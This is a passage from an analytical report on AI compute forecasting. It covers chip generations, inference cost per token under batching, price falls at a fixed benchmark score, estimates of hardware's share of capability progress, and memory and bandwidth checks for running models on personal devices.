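Developers could respond by buying chips faster, as in the last row, so that the number of chips per run grows 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. EPRI warns that the factors aren't independent, and that companies may accept slower growth. Developers can sustain faster growth for a while by taking a larger share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years. Once their share stops growing, fourfold growth would require the whole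 industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

Growth of 3x to 4x a year therefore seems a better central forecast than 5x for the years after 2027. Anyone who expects 5x growth to continue should be able to say where the additional chips will come from.

### One run repeated on older chips

To show the chips' contribution, the table compares the Grok 4 run with the same run done hypothetically on the A100 and the V100, which are one and two generations older than the H100. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic and the same utilisation on all three chips. Power is estimated with Epoch AI's method, which multiplies a chip's rated watts by 2.03 to account for other computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. This gives about 1.7 kilowatts per H100.

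| | H100 (2022) | A100 (2020) | V100 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to finish in 102 days | 100,000 | 317,000 | 791,000 |
| Peak power for that many chips | 170 MW | 310 MW | 580 MW |
| Electricity used | 310 GWh | 560 GWh | 1,050 GWh |
| Days needed with 100,000 chips | 102 | 325 | 811 |
| Days needed with 170 MW | 102 | 186 | 348 |

With V100s, the developer would need either eight times as many chips or more than two years, which is three times the 8.6-month limit. Using eight times as many chips would increase power use only 3.4 times, because each V100 draws less than half as much power as an H100.

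The V100 column is probably too favourable. If the older chips reached only 40% of peak, the run would need 1.13 million of them and 825 megawatts. Connecting that many chips would be hard. Each V100 also has at most 32 GB of memory, so the software would have to split the model into smaller pieces that exchange data more often.

In practice, nobody would have built such a cluster, and xAI would have trained a smaller model. With 100,000 V100s and 102 days, it could have done about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023. If training compute grows fivefold a year, going back two generations of chips would set it back about 15 months with the same number of chips, or about nine months with the same power.

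The result is similar for newer hardware. Epoch AI reports that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200 chips and drew 239 megawatts before cooling. Matching its 16-bit speed with A100s, again two generations older, would take about eight times as many chips (880,000) and three times the power (715 megawatts).

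## Working out how much better chips cut the cost of running models

New chips have cut the cost of running models by much more than their data sheets would lead one to expect. In independent tests, Nvidia's GB200 processed tokens at a seventh to a twentieth of the H100's cost, although its 8-bit arithmetic and its memory are each only about 2.5 times as fast. Most of the extra saving probably comes from how many users a group of linked chips can serve at once.

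### Batching on a rack of 72 chips

Batching saves money because a chip reads each weight from memory once and uses it for many users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for a GB200 rack, whose 72 GPUs can together read 576 TB/s from memory. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

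Reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds per token, or about 869 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens, however many users share the read. Each user also adds 0.5 milliseconds for reading the key-value cache and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can read and calculate at the same time, so a batch of B users takes whichever is longer:

time = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds

A GB200 costs a large owner $1.86 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, so the NVL72 rack costs $134 an hour.

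| Users at once | Time for the batch | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | $0.34 |
| 300 | 1.02 s | 294,000 | $0.13 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | $0.056 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 s | 667,000 | $0.056 |

Up to about 870 users, each new user adds very little cost. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, so adding users only slows everyone down. Doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the cost with 100 users but wouldn't change it with 2,000. Longer prompts need more arithmetic per user, so at 25,000 tokens arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users.

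Real racks fall short of this. Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, and found that chips reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth. Speculative decoding, a software technique, recovers some of the loss. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when bandwidth is the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the rack would produce about 400,000 tokens per second with speculative decoding and realistic losses.

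### Room for long contexts

The size of a batch is limited because the key-value caches of all its users must fit in memory. For Kimi K2.6, each user's cache takes 0.28 GB at 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 GB at 128,000. The next table compares a GB200 rack with a server of eight H100s, both storing the model at 4 bits.

| | Eight H100s | GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 13,400 GB |
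| Memory left after the weights | 140 GB | 12,900 GB |
| Memory left per GPU | 17.5 GB | 179 GB |
| 128,000-token conversations per GPU | 4 | 40 |

A GB200 has 2.3 times the memory of an H100 but can hold ten times as many conversations, because a GB200 rack stores one copy of the model's weights across 72 GPUs, while H100 servers store a copy for every eight.

AI agents depend heavily on this memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) shows this with a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of a coding agent. In its runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Most of the input repeats the previous step, so a system that still holds the cache can skip most of the prefill. Otherwise it has to fetch the cache from slower memory or recompute it.

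A group of eight B300s served 384 agents at once, and 91% of the needed context was in its fast memory. Eight B200s served 196 agents, with 73% of the needed context in fast memory. A B300 has about 1.5 times the memory of a B200, but the B300 group held almost twice as much context (43 million tokens against 22 million) because the model's weights took up the same space in both groups. Performance per dollar was similar because B300s cost more.

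### Linking chips into one pool

Linked chips also divide the work of reading the weights. In the GB200 rack, each GPU reads a 72nd of Kimi K2.6's weights, or 7 GB, in 0.87 milliseconds. In the H100 server, each GPU reads an eighth, or 62.5 GB, which takes 19 milliseconds and limits each user to about 54 tokens per second without speculative decoding. The rack reads the weights 21 times as fast because each GPU has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and the rack links 9 times as many GPUs.

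This works only if the links are fast, because the GPUs have to exchange data in every layer of a mixture-of-experts model. Owners can combine several H100 servers into a larger pool, but the network between servers is much slower than the NVLink connections inside a rack.

### Cost per token on two generations

With a measured speed, the cost of a token takes one line to calculate:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per chip × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

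SemiAnalysis publishes such speeds in InferenceX, an open benchmark that it runs on many kinds of chips. These results are for DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An H100 costs a large owner $1.17 an hour. At 54 tokens per second for each user, it processes 554 tokens per second in total, or 2 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.59. A GB200 costs $1.86 an hour and processes 22.7 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost $0.082.

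| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | H100, tokens per second per chip | GB200, tokens per second per chip | H100, cost per million | GB200, cost per million | Ratio of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 554 | 6,310 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| 77 | 224 | 5,707 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
| 100 | 149 | 4,728 | $2.18 | $0.109 | 20 |

A forecaster using the data sheets would expect a ratio of about 1.6, because the GB200 is 2.5 times as fast and costs 1.6 times as much. The measured ratio is higher at every per-user speed, and it grows as that speed rises. Faster service requires smaller batches, so the number of users the H100 system served at once fell from about 95 to 16.

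Memory capacity explains much of the H100's poor result. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits, more than the 640 GB in a server of eight H100s, so the model has to run across several servers. The H200 has the same processor and arithmetic speed but 141 GB of faster memory, so eight of them hold the model easily. At about 100 tokens per second for each user, SemiAnalysis measured 746 tokens per second per H200, five times the H100's result. The GB200's cost advantage falls to a factor of about four when it is compared with the H200 instead of the H100.

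Several things can distort these figures. The costs are spread over prompt and output tokens together, and assigning them all to output tokens would make the figures nine times as high. They are the owner's costs, not the prices customers pay. SemiAnalysis warns that when a system runs prefill and decode on separate chips, its results count only one of the two groups, which can make it look cheaper. Nvidia's best rack results in AgentX used such a split, so the GB200's lead here may be overstated. Developers also give less attention to software for older chips.

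Other tests still point to a large gain. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 at 4 bits had 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on agent work with the model Qwen3.5. NVIDIA reports that in a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H100's generation. In InferenceX's figures, the GB200 leads by 8 to 23 times in tokens per megawatt.

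Not every generation brings such a gain. In the same 8-bit test, SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 cost $0.09 per million tokens at 71 tokens per second for each user, about the same as a GB200. In September's MLPerf inference round, Rubin did 1.95 times the work of a GB300 at about 1.5 times the hourly cost, or about 1.3 times as much work per dollar. Multiplying the steps from the H100 to Rubin (7.2 × 1 × 1.3) gives about a ninefold gain over four years, or 75% a year. Most of that came from one change, linking 72 GPUs instead of eight, and Rubin racks still have 72. The gains are larger for users who want very fast service, but sustaining 75% a year for ordinary service would require another change of that kind.

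### The price of a fixed score

The prices customers pay depend on software and competition as well as chips. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They collected archived price lists from Artificial Analysis and multiplied each model's lowest token prices by the number of tokens it used on a test. The number of tokens matters because newer models often write much longer answers, which add to the cost without changing the price per token.

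Their regression for each test is:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price at a fixed score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, β₂ is about −1.67, so the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score:

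| Test | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | – | 1.6 |

The paper summarises this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The software-repair result rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall. The rate also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A rate measured near the frontier will therefore overestimate later price falls for the same ability.

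To split the fall, Gundlach and colleagues assume that open-weight models sell at close to cost, because any company can host them. Any extra fall among other models then reflects competition. They divide the open-weight fall by 1.43 for better hardware and attribute the rest to software. Applying that method to the table above gives:

| Source | GPQA-Diamond | Log share | Mock AIME | Log share |
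|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.2 | 70% | 3.3 | 48% |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 21% | 1.43 | 15% |
| Competition | 1.15 | 9% | 2.5 | 37% |
| Total | 5.3 | | 11.7 | |

The paper assumes a hardware factor based on Rahman's estimate for chips, but slightly misapplies that estimate. Rahman found that performance per dollar rose 30% a year, which lowers costs 1.3-fold. The paper's factor of 1.43 would mean that costs fell by 30%. A bigger problem is that performance per dollar leaves out memory and links. If hardware instead cut inference costs 1.75-fold a year, its share on GPQA-Diamond would be 33% and software's factor would drop to 2.6. That rate may be too high for a period when many hosts still used older chips, so a fifth to a third seems a fair range for hardware's share on that test.

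### Why the best model costs more each year

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The estimate is rough because only five to seven models set records on each test.

Both trends can hold because they track different models. Suppose the best model scores 60% and costs $10 to test. A year later, a cheaper model scores 60% for $2, while the new best model scores 75% and costs $50. The price of a 60% score has fallen fivefold, and the price of the best score has risen fivefold. Measured at constant prices, the new best model uses 25 times as much inference as the old one because it is larger or reasons for longer.

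A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a customer wants a fixed level of ability or the best model available. A company that always buys the best model may spend more over time, even as every model it used before gets cheaper.

### Capacity for agent work

Worldwide totals also show the gap between arithmetic speed and useful inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with a new index of inference performance to get the growth figures given earlier, 4.6-fold for agent capacity and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By this measure, each unit of 8-bit computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

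Memory bandwidth probably explains only part of the gap. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its computing capacity 3.4-fold, a ratio of 1.2. According to the data sheets, a B200 has slightly less bandwidth per unit of 8-bit speed than an H100. The other possible explanations are memory capacity, which is 44% higher per unit of 8-bit speed on the B300 than on the H100, and the spread of racks that link 72 GPUs. If these links explain most of the gap, growth in agent capacity should move closer to growth in computing capacity once older servers are a small part of the total.

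More capacity doesn't guarantee lower prices. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year. If supply grows more slowly than demand, the owners of that capacity can keep part of each cost reduction as profit.

### How cheaper inference raises capability

Cheaper inference also lets a fixed budget buy better results from the same model, most simply by letting it reason for longer. In Gundlach and colleagues' data on GPQA-Diamond, a tenfold increase in cost is associated with a rise in score from 60% to about 73%. Some of that gain comes from larger models, so it overstates the effect of longer reasoning alone. With cost held constant, progress on this test was about half as fast. Cost mattered less on the mathematics and software tests, possibly because developers had trained models specifically for those skills.

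Users can also spend the savings on more attempts. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, at least one of seven independent attempts will succeed 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷). If the cost per attempt falls sevenfold, those seven attempts cost as much as one did before. Attempts by the same model often share mistakes, so the real success rate is often below 79%. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right, for example by running a test on a computer program.

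Teams of agents use inference in a similar way, with a main agent splitting a job among several others, each with its own context. NVIDIA states that a single agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, so the cost per token largely determines how many agents a developer can afford. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports an upper estimate that the world could soon run nearly 2 billion agents, but only if they use cheap models.

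Cheaper inference can also improve models through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes about six, so training probably accounts for most of the arithmetic. Generation can still take a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic because it uses the chips inefficiently. In the InferenceX test, GB200s reached only about 9% of their 8-bit peak, even though most of the tokens were prompt tokens, which are easier to process in bulk.

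Suppose generation runs at 5% of peak and training at 33%, the figure for GB300s in the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark. Generation then takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of time per token and training takes 6 ÷ 0.33 = 18, so generation accounts for about 69% of the chip time. If only generation became three times as fast, the total would fall from 58 units to 31, and the developer could do almost twice as much reinforcement learning on the same chips.

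Measured gains are smaller so far. In MLPerf's reinforcement-learning test, Rubin was only 1.4 times as fast as the GB300. A large fall in the cost of serving users may therefore not speed up reinforcement learning by the same factor.

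## Estimating hardware's share of capability progress

Faster chips account for a smaller share of capability gains than of growth in training compute, because models also improve when developers find better algorithms and data. The usual calculation attributes 9% to 14% of capability progress to chips. If software gains come entirely from running known methods at a larger scale, chips' share is about a quarter.

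### The log-share calculation

Researchers measure software progress by how much less training compute a fixed capability needs each year. If better software cuts that to a third, a developer with the same chips gets a result that used to take three times the compute. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so a factor's log share is also its share of the gain in capability. For faster chips:

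chip share = ln 1.41 ÷ (ln 4.17 + ln s)

Here 1.41 is the yearly growth factor for speed per chip and 4.17 is the yearly growth factor for training compute, both from Epoch AI's data since 2018, and s is the yearly rate of software progress. If s is 3, the share is 0.344 ÷ (1.428 + 1.099), or 14%.

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Faster chips | More chips, longer runs and other compute growth | Software |
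|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 16% | 51% | 33% |
| 3-fold | 13-fold | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| 10-fold | 42-fold | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| 50-fold | 209-fold | 6% | 20% | 73% |

The result also depends on how the forecaster measures chip progress. Using speed per dollar, which grew about 1.3-fold a year, lowers the estimate from 14% to 10%.

These shares of growth do not measure how progress would change if chips stopped improving. A 14% share would mean 14% slower progress only if developers kept adding chips and lengthening training runs at the same rate, and software improved just as fast. Without better chips, developers might scale up more slowly or put more effort into software.

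### Software progress on a single scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, using this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 a year.

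To separate compute from software, the researchers studied three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models of different sizes that share a training recipe, so differences within a family come mainly from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. With compute held constant, frontier models improved by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

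Compute growth of 4.17-fold a year should add 0.168 × 1.428, or 0.24, to capability. Adding 0.30 for software gives 0.54, close to the observed 0.55. Faster chips contribute 0.168 × 0.344, or about 0.06, which is 11% of the total.

But the slope comes from only twelve models, and the families disagree:

| Family | Capability gain per unit of ln compute | Software progress per year | 95% interval | Chip share |
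|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2–10 | 11% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1–10 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7–50 | 8% |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When extra compute seems to help less, the method attributes more of the observed progress to software.

Other methods are no more precise. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter reviews estimates with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and many of the estimates assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. This can badly bias the result if the developers with the most compute also have the best software.

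A simpler comparison in the same essay avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad knowledge test. Matching that score with GPT-3's methods would have taken much more compute, which implies software progress of 2- to 5-fold a year. This estimate is one reason to keep 3-fold in the range, even if 10-fold is a fair guess once post-training is included.

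### What 809 models show about compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, appear to find a much larger role for compute. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

logit(score) = constant + β × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

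The period term captures software progress that all developers share. The developer term captures the "secret sauce", meaning methods that make one company's models consistently better at a given amount of compute. The remainder covers differences between individual models.

At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Shared software progress raised effective compute 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, while the compute of the top model in the data grew almost 5,000-fold. If chips account for 24% of the growth in training compute, multiplying that share by 80% to 90% would attribute 19% to 22% of capability progress to chips.

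That calculation overstates the role of chips, because the 5,000-fold growth is far above the trend. The first top model in the data is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in the same period. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the 6PD formula puts its training compute at 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model.

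The software estimate is more useful. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so a 7.5-fold gain is about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with Epoch AI's figure of 4.17-fold annual compute growth, this implies that compute accounts for 53% of progress, including 13% from chips. The chip share would be lower if the leading developers' private methods also improved over time, because the 7.5-fold gain includes only shared progress.

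Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same developer. After adjusting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Estimates of software progress based on two models can therefore vary widely depending on which two are compared. Software matters more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold over the period.

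### Innovations that pay off at scale

Some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, which breaks the log-share method's assumption that compute and software are separate factors. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A developer that adopted the design early and then only bought more chips would seem to make software progress every year.

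*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much past progress was of this kind. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model and removed one improvement at a time, such as a newer way of marking word order or of adjusting the weights. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the older design made training 7.9 times as efficient, well below the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

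They then trained two designs at a range of sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now standard, lets each token draw directly on earlier ones. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a higher (worse) loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Removing the improvements made since 2017 barely changed how the transformer scaled.

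Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large run of 2023 by their estimate, gives this split:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Log share | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance between parameters and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% | Yes |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% | No |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% | |

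Software gains total about 2.1-fold a year, but 88% of that depends on scale, so small models improved much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, software gains over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware.

This means that part of what the standard calculation credits to software belongs to compute, and so partly to chips. Let φ be the fraction of software progress, in logarithms, that comes from larger scale. Chips provide 24% of compute growth, so their corrected share is:

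chip share = 0.24 × (1.428 + φ × ln s) ÷ (1.428 + ln s)

| Software progress per year | None depends on scale | Half does | All does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 14% | 19% | 24% |
| 6-fold | 11% | 17% | 24% |
| 10-fold | 9% | 17% | 24% |

In the last column, the rate of software progress no longer matters, because all progress comes from compute and hardware's share of it equals chips' share of compute growth. With φ at 88% and software progress at 3-fold a year, hardware's share is 23%.

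The 88% figure is a weak basis for a forecast. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result relies on extending a curve across five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the study extended it to 10²³ FLOP and found a total gain above 20,000-fold, which shows how much the total depends on the fitted curves and the end point. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have scaled better than the experiments suggest.

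Even if the curves are right, the estimated rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but makes no progress when measured against ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold. Davidson expects AI companies to compare new methods with those of a few months earlier, in which case scale would inflate their estimates only slightly.

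The switch to transformers is also over, and a forecast for 2030 requires knowing how much current methods depend on scale, which nobody outside the large developers can measure well. If up to half of software progress depends on scale, chips account for 9% to 19% of capability progress across these software rates. About 15% is a reasonable central estimate, and 24% is a useful upper estimate.

### Better data and post-training

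Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better training data, which may be the largest source of recent gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 44-fold reduction over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data account for about two-thirds of that reduction on a log scale.

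The gains from data and design were mostly independent, but they may not carry over to large models. A small model has limited capacity, so filtering out poor text helps it a lot. A large model can learn from more text of all kinds, and strict filtering would force it to train on the same text many times. Patel and Han also argue that new designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and saving memory. Measuring efficiency at a fixed compute budget does not capture that benefit.

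Gains from better data can also depend on compute that goes uncounted. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the contribution of the teacher's compute appears as software progress. This lowers hardware's measured share of progress, most of all for small models.

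Post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, is harder still to include in these estimates because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Yet it can produce large gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3.

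Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Much of this gain comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which both become cheaper as chips get better at inference. The 1.41-fold growth in arithmetic speed may therefore be the wrong hardware rate for this half of progress, but nobody has published the data needed to replace it.

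### The acceleration in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published new evidence about pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity, a form of loss, of the company's models before any post-training. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

The evaluation organisation METR fitted a line with one bend to the published figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in compute would normally make loss fall more slowly over time, because each tenfold increase lowers loss by less than the one before.

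Chip trends can't explain a change of this size. Even if loss fell by the same amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a fall 7.1 times as fast would need 7.1 times as much growth on a log scale. To keep their old share of progress, chips would have to become 11 times as fast every year (1.41^7.1). In the two years from the B200 to Rubin, speed rose only 1.6-fold at 16 bits and 3.5-fold at 8 bits. Rubin also went on sale months after the acceleration began.

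Hardware more plausibly contributed through chips that OpenAI had already installed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and solved the problem around March 2026, after which it could apply two years of research at once and use its spare compute for several larger runs. But more efficient chips supplied only about a fifth of the growth in OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, so most of any spare compute came from buying more chips.

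The long stall before 2026 supports this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had only slightly better pretraining than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The 2026 rate looks extreme when divided by such a slow one. If the faster fall lasted nine months, log-perplexity fell by about 0.19 over the four years since GPT-3.5, or 0.047 a year, and the 2026 rate is about three times that average. For a forecast beyond 2027, the average is a safer starting point than the 2026 rate, unless new data show the faster fall continuing after OpenAI has used up its backlog.

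Measurement problems could also account for part of the bend. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how GPT-4o and later models divide text into tokens. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. Kaplan points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so even a perfect measurement of loss would cover only part of progress.

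Broader measures of capability had sped up earlier. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain on their scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three of four measures, around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

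The blogger nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. A new generation of chips would more likely have sped up both companies at about the same time. Each company's adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning fits this timing better, though help from AI coding agents may explain part of Anthropic's speedup.

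A forecaster who expects the acceleration to last should therefore raise the rate of software progress and leave the chip trend unchanged. In the standard calculation, this lowers chips' share of capability progress, to 6% if software progress reaches 50-fold a year, even though chips improve as fast as before.

### Compute for experiments

Hardware also affects how quickly researchers find better software. They usually try an idea on small models first, but the Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests may also lead researchers to drop scale-dependent innovations that would have worked well in a large run. Avoiding either mistake takes large experiments, and chips 1.41 times as fast let a team run 41% more of them in the same time.

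The standard calculation counts the resulting discoveries as software progress. As a rough correction, the formula with φ can include progress that depends on growth in experiment compute. If half of software progress depends on compute through either route, and experiment compute grows about as fast as training compute, chips again account for 17% to 19%. The one-half share is an assumption, because no published study has measured how much software progress would slow if researchers had fewer chips.

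Developers also use chips to run AI systems that do research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research output as a mix of human and AI work:

R = (α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

L is human research labour, and X is AI labour, which equals inference compute multiplied by the work each unit of compute can do. α is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

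Suppose X is ten times L, and better chips double X. Research output rises by only 11% if AI can do half of the tasks, because people still have to do the rest, but by 83% if AI can do 90% of them. The same improvement in chips would then speed up software progress much more than it does today. Capability would rise less than research output because new ideas get harder to find. The model also leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments.

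## Checking whether a model will run on a given device

A phone, laptop or gaming card can run a model usefully only if it has enough memory, bandwidth and arithmetic speed, and can shed the heat. A device can meet three of these requirements and still fail the fourth.

| Check | Calculation | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | parameters × bytes per parameter + context tokens × cache bytes per token + room for the system | More memory, fewer bits |
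| Writing speed | at most memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token | More bandwidth, fewer bits |
| Time to read a prompt | at least 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens ÷ FLOP/s | Faster arithmetic |
| Sustained use | speed once the device is hot; battery energy ÷ energy per token | Better cooling, less energy per token |

The bytes read per token are the weights used for that token plus the key-value cache. A "4-bit" file takes more than half a byte per parameter because it also stores scaling factors and usually keeps some layers at higher precision. Q4_K_M, a common format on personal devices, averages about 4.85 bits, or 0.61 bytes, per parameter.

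The examples below use these specifications:

| Device | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro (A19 Pro chip, 2025) | 12 | about 77 | not published |
| iPhone 18 Pro (A20 Pro chip, 2026) | not published | about 115 | not published |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 | 1,792 | 3,352 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer | 128 | 273 | 1,000 |
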